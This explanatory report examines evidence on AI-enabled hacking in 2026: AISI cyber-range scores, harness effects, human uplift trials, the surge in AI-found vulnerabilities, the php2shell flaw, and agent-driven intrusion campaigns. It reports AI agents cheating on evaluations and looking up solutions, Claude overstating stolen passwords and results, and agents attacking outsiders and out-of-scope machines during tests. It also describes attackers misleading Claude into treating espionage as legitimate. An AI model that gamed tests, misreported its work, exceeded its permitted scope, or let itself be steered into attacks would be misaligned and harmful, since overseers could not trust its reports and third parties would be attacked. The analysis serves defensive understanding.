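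Small gains in reliability per step could account for that change. Under the assumptions of the earlier ten-step example, a model would need to get each of the 32 steps right 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 99.3% of the time to finish eight in ten. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and models tend to stall at particular ones, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11. Gaining one new skill could therefore be enough for a model that never finished to start finishing often.

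Progress on Cooling Tower has been less steady. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the attempt didn't test its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in May, but by late July no other model had done so, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Opus 5 captured three of the range's five flags in its best attempts. AISI drew no strong conclusion about whether Opus 5 could attack industrial systems on its own.

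### How results rise with the token budget

AISI also plots how many steps a model has completed against the tokens it has used. According to The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o level off early on these charts, while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at its budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. Its score therefore applies only to that budget, and its upper limit is unknown.

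The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the step from one million to 10 million tokens is as wide as the step from 10 million to 100 million. Each further gain takes more tokens than the last. AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens, so the gap between their final scores and those of newer models at 100 million reflects a tenfold increase in tokens as well as progress in the models.

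Even a run that uses the full budget of 100 million tokens costs little compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. Such a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 a run, a model that finished three runs in ten would cost about $280 per completed attack. A model with cheaper tokens won't necessarily complete an attack for less, because it may finish few runs or none. V4-Pro, for example, got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

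### Why the ranges are easier than real networks

AISI's agents start with access to the network, as in "assumed breach" simulations, a recognised form of security testing. Happe and Cito (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that organisations commission these simulations because they expect some attackers to get in eventually and want to limit the damage. The design is sensible, but its results apply only to attackers who have already got in. If an agent could get into 10% of the companies on a list and take over 60% of the networks it entered, it would succeed against 6% of the companies, but a range that starts inside the network would measure only the 60%.

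The ranges in the table also have no defenders. The software records suspicious activity, but no one acts on it, so the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. An agent that tries every password on every machine can score as well as one that moves quietly. In a company with a competent security team, the noisy agent might lose its access within minutes. This matters because the agents that criminals use are noisy, as the NCSC found in autumn 2026.

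In every range, AISI also plants a route from the starting point to the goal, using weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A real network may have several routes or none, and an attacker can waste days looking for one that does not exist. The ranges are also small. About 20 machines is realistic for a firm like the tile wholesaler but not for a bank.

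Two other features of the tests can make scores overstate how well agents would do in real attacks. First, AISI has the developers' misuse filters switched off and has allowed internet access as standard in its cyber testing. In one test with internet access, agents acted against real outsiders. Second, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for an attack it could not carry out. In their own tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents look up published solutions.

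AISI took these limits into account when it judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security, once the model has access. The claim is narrow but applies to a lot of companies. The tile wholesaler has no security team, so a test without defenders resembles its situation fairly well.

### Tests on defended networks

AISI's range "Doing Life" resembles The Last Ones but adds defences that work without anyone watching. Every machine has anti-virus software, old and insecure communication protocols are disabled, and network traffic must carry cryptographic signatures so that an attacker cannot tamper with it. As of July, no model had completed all 23 steps of the range. Opus 5 had reached step 22, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview had reached step 21.

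These measures did not hold for long. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could both sometimes finish the range. Mythos 5 was not new by then, but its result had improved to two completions in ten attempts. Either it was unlucky in July, which is possible because a model that finishes a fifth of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, or AISI may have changed the set-up.

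Active defence is harder to simulate. The security company Irregular has built a private test, CyScenarioBench, that includes simulated employees who vary in how careful they are and defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges. Mythos 5 solved 47.0% on average, Opus 5 33.7%, Opus 4.8 24.4% and Sonnet 5 3.3%. Opus 5's score is far below its eight in ten on The Last Ones, but the monitoring may not explain the gap, because Irregular's scenarios also differ in their goals, their length and how many wrong turns they offer.

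Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues isolated the effect of defenders by running the same networks with and without them. Without defenders, their attacking agent at worst captured 41% of the flags, across eight scenarios on an open-source test platform, and at best took complete control of professional exercises designed for military and corporate training. They then added AI defenders, which could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. They tested three arrangements: one defender at a bottleneck in the network, one on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines.

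With the most effective arrangement, the attacker's share of flags fell from 100% to zero on both a 6-machine and a 30-machine network. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a corporate exercise, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed but only reduced the number of machines it took by 45%, from 11 to about six.

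A smaller defending model did worse in the same corporate exercise, although it detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model had. It failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the network. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

The experiment covers few scenarios, and most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI security tools, or for the company that supplied the professional exercises. Its AI defenders also had an unusual degree of freedom, with full control of every machine. A company that allowed this would have to worry about the agent breaking something its staff needed. Still, the comparison suggests that scores on undefended ranges can overstate the danger to a well-defended network by a large factor, and that a poor defender may be no better than none.

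Some evidence also comes from a live network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating agents that other researchers ran on a university network of 8,000 machines to compare it with ten human penetration testers. It outperformed nine of them. Some of the skill that models show on ranges evidently carries over to large live networks.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

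Most of the problems described so far make AI attackers look more capable than they are. AISI's fixed budget and simple harness make them look less capable, because an attacker can spend more than 100 million tokens and use a better harness.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that an offensive capability always depends on the harness and the scoring method as well as the model. If that is right, restricting access to one model removes only part of the capability, and a single test score for a model may partly reflect what the harness contributed.

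Their evidence is an experiment with a very small language model (1.2 billion parameters) that runs on a consumer laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it. The system found all nine with expert-built support, which included pattern-matching rules that flag suspicious code, a hand-made collection of inputs likely to crash the program, and a standard tool that detects memory errors. Without the hand-made parts, the model triggered none of the flaws. It pointed to two of the faulty lines but named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

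Conventional tools found most of the flaws, so the result does not show that a good harness turns a weak model into a strong hacker. Hand-made inputs and pattern-matching rules found seven of the nine, and the only flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code was also found by another part of the system. The researchers had also revised the harness through five versions against the same nine flaws, so it would probably do worse on a program it was not built for. They call the experiment a case study and agree that it does not generalise. It shows that a combined score can be misleading, but it does not measure how much a harness adds to a model that is already good at hacking.

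Riegler and colleagues cite other researchers' comparison of publicly ranked harnesses running the same model on 89 command-line tasks. Success rates ranged from about 20% to 80%. These were general computing tasks and the best harnesses were presumably tuned for them, but the fourfold range is much larger than the difference between one model and its successor on most tests. Some harness changes matter much less. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on the browser test ExploitBench with the harness supplied by the test's creators. Adding automatic prompts to keep trying whenever the model gave up early raised its average score only from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16.

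The harness distorts estimates of what AI can do at a given moment more than estimates of how fast it is improving. If AISI's harness holds every model back equally, all the scores are too low, but newer models still score higher than older ones. The trend would be misleading only if a good harness helped newer models more or less than older ones.

Few attackers may be able to build a good harness, which is a fair argument for restricting frontier models. The nine-out-of-nine system took specialist knowledge and months of revision, and the small model was useless without it. This suggests that an amateur with only a weak model could do very little. But state-backed groups have the expertise to build a harness, and an amateur can download one that somebody else has built. The attackers the NCSC described in autumn 2026 were already using ready-made agent software.

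### People attacking with and without AI

On a range, professional testers set up the agent and choose its instructions. Measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a particular kind of person can already do, requires controlled trials in which some people attack with AI and others without it. Only a few such trials exist for hacking.

In an early test, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta studied 31 of its security specialists and 31 of its other technical employees. All of them spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both a search engine and the Llama 3 405B model. Any improvement in the second hour could therefore have come from practice or easier challenges as well as from the model.

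AISI commissioned a stricter trial from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND randomly divided 157 people into a group with AI and a group without, and participants attempted three complete attack chains. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

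AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest one, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with more technical skill. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this was not significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, perhaps because it taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue. It also hindered people at times, as half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request.

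These results don't rule out uplift from AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains could not reveal a difference between the groups. The easiest chain could have revealed one, but the groups were small. With 40 novices in each group, for example, chance could shift the measured difference by about 20 points either way, enough to hide a real effect of 18 points.

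The trial was also out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had used AI as a chatbot for up to eight hours and had to carry out its suggestions themselves.

RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, since the researchers put almost no security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only to deal with stuck processes. But no novices took part in the follow-up, and a researcher who knows a challenge has a solution may recognise a stuck process where a beginner would give up. In one case, a model also had an easier task because it used progress another model had left on the target.

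*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of 40 people, matched in pairs mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, starting from outside.

The researchers gave points for each security problem a participant demonstrated, from one for minor information to eight for complete control of a machine. People with AI averaged 65.95 points and those without averaged 26.75. The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest score, 158, went to someone without it. The network had an outer part that faced the internet and inner parts that an attacker could reach only through the outer part. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI demonstrated a problem on an inner machine,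 compared with three of the 20 without.

The researchers also let the agent attack the network alone. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never got into the inner network. It spent its time on one web application, where it kept finding more problems but no way further in. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant told it to go back to a different one, and from there the agent reached the inner network. When another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. A third participant accepted the same kind of report and stopped.

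Human judgement therefore seems to have supplied something the agent lacked, at least in its one attempt alone. AISI's results, in which models finish whole networks without help, are consistent with this because AISI tested stronger models and started them inside the network, past the point where this agent got stuck. The trial suggests that a range that starts attackers inside the network can leave out one of the hardest parts of an attack, getting in.

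AI also made people less careful. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked machines outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without. Criminals have no permitted area, but the same carelessness would give defenders more activity to notice.

Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect than RAND did, and several differences between the studies may explain why. Their participants had an agent instead of a chatbot, and a newer model, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing. They also counted partial progress, while RAND mainly measured whether people finished a chain.

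It is unclear whether beginners or experts gain more from AI. RAND's figures suggest beginners do, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the reverse from a capture-the-flag contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less skilled teams with agents had weaker results. Teams appear to have chosen whether to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training. RAND's trial was better designed but tested chatbots rather than agents, so neither result establishes how agents affect beginners' performance.

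The answer matters because there are far more unskilled people than skilled ones. Suppose 100 people can already break into a company like the tile wholesaler, and another 10,000 would like to but can't. Making the 100 experts twice as productive would add the equivalent of 100 attackers, while giving just 5% of the amateurs the ability to break in would add 500. A range result is equally consistent with both cases. A trial that gave novices a current agent and a whole network to attack could help show which is happening, but it would have to be quick. RAND's trial took more than eight months from its first participants to publication, and by then an agent could solve every challenge in it.

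## Flaws in real software: how many AI finds and how many attackers use

Most of the tests described so far used flaws that researchers planted or chose. Public records list flaws found in real software, including the software that runs banks, hospitals and websites, so they are evidence of what AI does outside the laboratory. By mid-November 2026, those records held more than twice as many new flaws as in all of 2025, mostly because of AI. Attackers use only a small share of the recorded flaws, but that share has stayed about the same, so the number they use has roughly doubled too.

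### How a flaw goes from discovery to attack

Somebody first has to find the flaw, by reading the code or by feeding the program strange inputs until it malfunctions. AI has probably sped up this step the most, because a model can read code without stopping and test its own guesses.

The finder then reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who have to work out whether it is real. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, has a small security team for this. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. AI helps the team check reports and group duplicates, but it also greatly increases the number that arrive. According to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026), the team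 published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for each published vulnerability.

A real flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in an international catalogue. Authorised bodies assign these numbers, and the PHP project assigns those for PHP. Having a CVE number doesn't mean that a flaw is dangerous.

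The maintainers also have to write, test and release a patch, and then every user has to install it. AI can draft a patch quickly, but somebody still has to check that it doesn't break anything else. At PHP, a person works on every patch.

Attackers may write an exploit before or after the patch comes out, and AI has been able to help them write exploits for some time. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two standard security tools exploited none.

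If a victim or researcher notices an attack and reports it, the flaw may go on a list of exploited vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one of these lists, which federal agencies have to act on. Since attacks can go unnoticed, attackers can use a flaw long before it is listed.

### Project Glasswing and its ledger

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave major software firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days on its own, including critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

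Some zero-days are flaws that nobody could exploit in practice, so a count of "thousands of zero-days" shows how good the model is at finding flaws but is much weaker evidence of how many would help an attacker.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, about 4% of the flaws have a fix.

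The true backlog may be smaller because some reports may be recent, maintainers may reject others, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Still, bookkeeping alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The backlog also becomes more dangerous with time. Attackers presumably can't see the details of unfixed flaws, but they could find the same ones with a similar model. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, then by November anyone running a good open model may have been able to find some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April.

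### The totals and the exploited share

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were publicly recorded between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

The number of software flaws published each year was already growing before AI became good at finding them. According to Amazon's cloud division, AWS, it grew 21% a year from 2013, to over 40,000 in 2024. At that rate, it would have reached about 59,000 in 2026. At the pace recorded up to mid-November, the year will end with about 114,000, nearly twice as many. The latest doubling took about a year, compared with more than three and a half years at 21% growth.

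VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This may sound reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the total multiplied by the share:

2025: just under 50,000 × 1.4% = just under 700

2026, to mid-November: 100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400

If the number of exploited flaws had stayed at 700, the share of flaws exploited would have fallen to 0.7%. Some fall was to be expected, since AI can search obscure programs that no attacker cares about. The share held steady instead, which suggests that attackers are using more flaws, although the people who track exploitation may also have become better at spotting it.

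This seems to conflict with the official view on 3 November, when experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws, but the two may be measuring different things. VulnCheck presumably counts each exploited flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand, while the experts may have meant the volume of attacks. For the same reason, twice as many exploited flaws need not mean twice as many victims. The attacker who broke into the tile wholesaler needed only one way in, so a second would have added little.

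Late recording has the opposite effect. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544 (GCVE-0-2026-17544)* (2026) reproduces the public record of an earlier PHP flaw, published on 30 July. In that record, CISA judged that attackers could automate an attack on the flaw and that the technical impact would be total. CISA also entered "Exploitation: none", but it did so on the day the flaw was published, when attackers had hardly had time to try.

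If attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, but only 70% of those cases are known at the time of the count, the measured share is 1.4%. Among 100,000 flaws, the count would show 1,400 exploited instead of 2,000. The error is larger in a year when the number of flaws grows rapidly, because more of them are recent. The 2026 share may well rise as more cases are discovered.

The surge is also a problem for the people who install patches. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). If attackers exploited the average share of these flaws, they would use about 20, and probably more because so many organisations use Microsoft's products. Administrators can't know in advance which flaws those will be, so they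 have to treat many of the others as if they would be exploited too.

### php2shell: from first signs to a patch

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, together known as php2shell, caused alarm around the world. If PHP ran out of memory or hit a fatal error at the wrong moment, it could keep using incomplete or outdated data. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) compares this to a hotel that clears a room but forgets to cancel the old key card. An attacker could use the flaws, which were at least a decade old, to run commands on a web server without a password.

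A human developer saw the first signs of the problem while fixing a finding from an outside audit of PHP in 2024. The developer noticed that PHP could mishandle running out of memory. The team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit this but found no way to do it. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus, could not agree on a fix, and stopped and restarted the work for months. The PHP Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure".

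On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, Calif researcher Ryan Austin reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw. On 24 August, the security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it.

Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other tools. According to Popular AI, the models worked through failed tests and proposed the next experiment, while people chose the direction. Austin credited knowledge of old PHP bugs and warned that generic prompts would not uncover every flaw. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear.

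People had noticed this problem two years before the discovery but had missed how to exploit it. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) is therefore only partly right to report the discovery as proof that AI can find critical flaws that people had missed for decades. The missed exploit may be more worrying for defenders, because software makers have long put off fixing flaws that seemed too hard to use, and Wiz described this attack as "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" was closing quickly.

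### php2shell: from the patch to exploitation

The working attack made the fix PHP's top priority, and the team planned to release it on 22 October. The following weeks went like this:

- 12 October: PHP reserved CVE numbers for the two flaws, according to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log kept by a company that runs decoy machines to watch for attacks.
- 17 October: Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent attempt to use the flaws, as CJ Moses of Amazon later disclosed. Amazon does not know how the attacker had learned of them, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.
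- 20 October: The CVE numbers began to circulate online, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of the attack by mistake.
- 21 October: The software supplier Chainguard released repaired versions more than six hours before PHP's announcement. GreyNoise saw the first related activity on its machines less than an hour after Chainguard's release. PHP released the patches that afternoon, and CISA said that it had not yet seen any exploitation.
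- 22 October: The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The security firm Sophos withdrew a report of a successful attack.
- 23 October: Dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that no attempt had succeeded, and that most of the available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.
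- 24 October: Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity reported that an attacker had run code on the company's decoy machines. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, describes this as the first apparent success.
- 26 October: CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.
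- 28 October: GreyNoise recorded its first two successful attacks. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to get into a real network.
- 19 November: PHP had patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for php2shell, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

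Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, points out that within five days CISA went from seeing no exploitation to listing the flaws as exploited. The listing does not prove that anyone had broken into a real network by then, because CISA counts failed attempts as "active exploitation". Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that CISA declined to say what it had seen. By CISA's definition, exploitation had started by 17 October, nine days before the listing. Security researchers were watching these flaws closely, so the delay for an obscure flaw is probably much longer.

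Early reports can also be wrong. Besides Sophos, the security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to php2shell on 23 October. It withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

Counts differ even for the break-in reported on 28 October. Corvin counted 24 compromised firewalls, while The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported 25 servers in what appears to be the same intrusion. The Hacker News described the exploit as AI-assisted, so AI seems to have helped people use these flaws in attacks as well as find them.

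Two of the 209,276 attempts GreyNoise recorded succeeded, or about one in 105,000. That low rate does not mean an unpatched server was safe. Most attempts probably used exploits that could never have worked, and both successes came from a single address within an hour and a half of each other. An attacker with a working exploit could break in however often others failed. Still, mass exploitation had not appeared by 27 October, and the alarm of the first few days was well out of proportion to the damage.

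### Who gains: attackers or defenders?

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI makes old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. The Glasswing ledger, with 22 unfixed flaws for every fixed one, supports this, as does the slow spread of the PHP patches. Greig cites a count of 42 million PHP services on the open internet, of which just over 10 million had the patch after six days. About three-quarters were still unpatched, including many that run versions too old to update.

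Some organisations may not know that they use PHP. Cisco found the flaws in several of its products, including Duo Access Gateway, and Oracle found them in its backup software. The tile wholesaler could have patched its website on the first day and still had a vulnerable gateway.

Those who think defenders will gain point out that defenders often get the best models first, through programmes such as Glasswing and Patch the Planet. php2shell is fairly good evidence for this view. A flaw had been in PHP for a decade, and the team had failed to fix it for two years, but it had a patch 71 days after the first AI-aided attack report. For the first 67 of those days, nobody outside the group preparing the fix is known to have tried the attack. If criminals had found it first, website owners might have learned of it only when their own sites were broken into.

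AI can also help fix flaws. Wiz used its models to check the PHP patches as well as to develop attacks. In October, Microsoft fixed more than 12 times as many flaws as in an average month of any earlier year, so fixing has probably sped up at least somewhat.

A more lasting defence is to prove that whole classes of flaw are absent. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found on the way. Such work used to be very slow; verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

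A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proof shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The php2shell flaws were memory errors, so proofs of this kind address the right kind of flaw. But PHP is much larger than a single library and has to work with add-ons its developers don't control.

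Much of the disagreement comes from treating "fixing" as one step, when a patch must be both written and installed. AI has sped up the writing, at least for companies as rich as Microsoft, but much less for small teams of maintainers. It has done little so far to get patches installed. Justin Timothy of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that very large organisations patch immediately and that small and medium-sized businesses, which lack the budget, would suffer most. So in the near term, AI probably helps large, well-run organisations defend themselves and leaves firms like the wholesaler more exposed.

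Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI has so far helped attackers exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, but has not got them into systems with sound basic security. Most of the evidence still fits that view, but php2shell was nearly an exception. No patch was available on 17 October, so even a well-maintained server would have had the flaw.

Yang thinks the attackers' advantage could be temporary, because AI running alongside a website might one day install urgent patches automatically without interrupting the site. Owners would have to trust the AI to change a working system unsupervised, and a bad patch could take the site down, as an attack could. The risk would probably be worth taking for a firm that has left its gateway unpatched for two years.

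## Individual incidents: attackers using AI, and AI systems that attacked during tests

Incident reports are the most direct evidence of how people have used AI against real targets. In the best-known attack of 2025, people approved each major step an AI agent took. By October 2026, attackers were giving agents long lists of websites and letting the agents do nearly everything else. In two tests in July 2026, AI systems attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to.

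An incident report describes one case in detail, much like a medical case report. Its value depends on how the investigators learned what the AI did and whether anyone else confirmed the harm.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gives no evidence for this. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, which would be one target in six if a handful means about five.

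The group had built software that ran many copies of Claude at once and gave each a small part of the job. People chose the targets and misled Claude into treating the work as legitimate. Claude then mapped the victims' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. Claude needed human approval to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and to finalize which data to take.

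Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. These figures depend heavily on how one measures the work. In one example in the report, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours going through a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. People therefore accounted for roughly 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples, and their share of the requests sent would be smaller still. However, they made nearly all the decisions about whom to attack and whether to go ahead.

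Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second. That is too fast for a person working by hand, so a program was doing the work, but ordinary scanning tools are just as fast without using AI. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. It would have missed any work the group did by hand or with other tools, and Claude's true share would then be lower.

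Security researchers were sceptical from the start. The report does not name the victims or give the technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other firms would need to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he found it hard to believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had originally given the peak rate as thousands of requests per second.

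Some of the report supports the sceptics. Claude often overstated its results, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also found that the group relied mostly on free, standard security tools. Anthropic took this to mean that less experienced groups might soon copy the method, but it could also suggest that AI added little.

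The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that Anthropic was right about this. They also make Tentler's doubt harder to maintain, since other investigators have now seen agents do similar work. But they can't confirm the 80 to 90% figure, which rests on records Anthropic has not published. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Anthropic found that the group stole data from some victims and apparently passed its access to other teams, but did not say how much data the group stole.

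### The website campaign of October 2026

A year later, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a campaign in progress while searching the internet for control panels of Cairn, an open-source harness that coordinates several AI agents. Many operators had forgotten to protect their panels, so anyone who found one could read it. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 panels that were probably being used for crime.

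These panels are better evidence of what AI did than the speed of requests. An operator gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. Its agents post each fact they discover, and what they intend to try next, on a shared board until they reach the goal or fail. The operator can add hints to the same board. An investigator can therefore see the agents' steps and the instructions people gave them.

Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation. Satter (2026), in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, reported that the operation began on 25 September, and that by mid-October its agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They succeeded against more than 100 companies, about 8% of the sites they tried.

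Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. That is about $4 per attempt, or about $50 per success including the cost of failed attempts. The earlier estimate for AISI's simulated corporate network was about $280 per completed attack, but that was for a whole network rather than a single website. At $50 a breach, an attacker would make a good profit even if the tile wholesaler's website yielded only a few hundred dollars' worth of stolen card numbers.

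A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. If the failed attempts took as long, the agents worked for around 27,600 hours in three weeks, with about 55 attacks running at once on average. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 13 years to work that long. The comparison is crude, since a skilled person might give up on a hopeless site within minutes, but it shows why attackers care about agents that can work unsupervised.

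Fagerland told Reuters that the agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. He had assumed they would need at least some supervision. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for related systems, found a less obvious one and got in after hours of trial and error. Fagerland said this was not the work of a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's tools.

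This is close to a fully autonomous attack, which nobody had yet reported in February, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the agents did not carry out two stages. An automated process supplied the targets, after confirming that the sites were real shops, had enough visitors and accepted orders. And the aim seems to have been to gain lasting access to the shops' payment systems and make money from it later, so the agents did not complete the crime.

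The Reuters headline's claim that one hacker ran the campaign is also uncertain. Fagerland described a cluster of activity on 14 panels that were "likely associated", and referred to those behind it as a group. If ten people ran the panels, they averaged about ten successful breaches each, not 100. That would still be a lot for three weeks, but weaker evidence of how far AI can extend a single criminal's reach.

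The harm is the least certain part of the incident, because Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken. Reuters identified the victims from the panels and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken corrective action and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance company SharkNinja said the attack hit a separate site holding only product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that attackers had got in, and the other victims did not reply.

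So the figure of more than 100 breaches seems to come mostly from the agents' own records. Since Claude exaggerated its successes in the 2025 campaign, some of these breaches may not be real. But companies have good reasons to ignore a reporter who asks whether they were hacked, so their silence is not evidence that nothing happened.

Other campaigns using the same kind of tools did clearer damage. Another hacker Fagerland observed stole a large collection of credit card data. In September, the Israeli security firm Gambit had described a series of agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies, in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 card records. Fagerland looked for the open panels because Gambit had found Cairn on a criminal's server.

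### ARTEX

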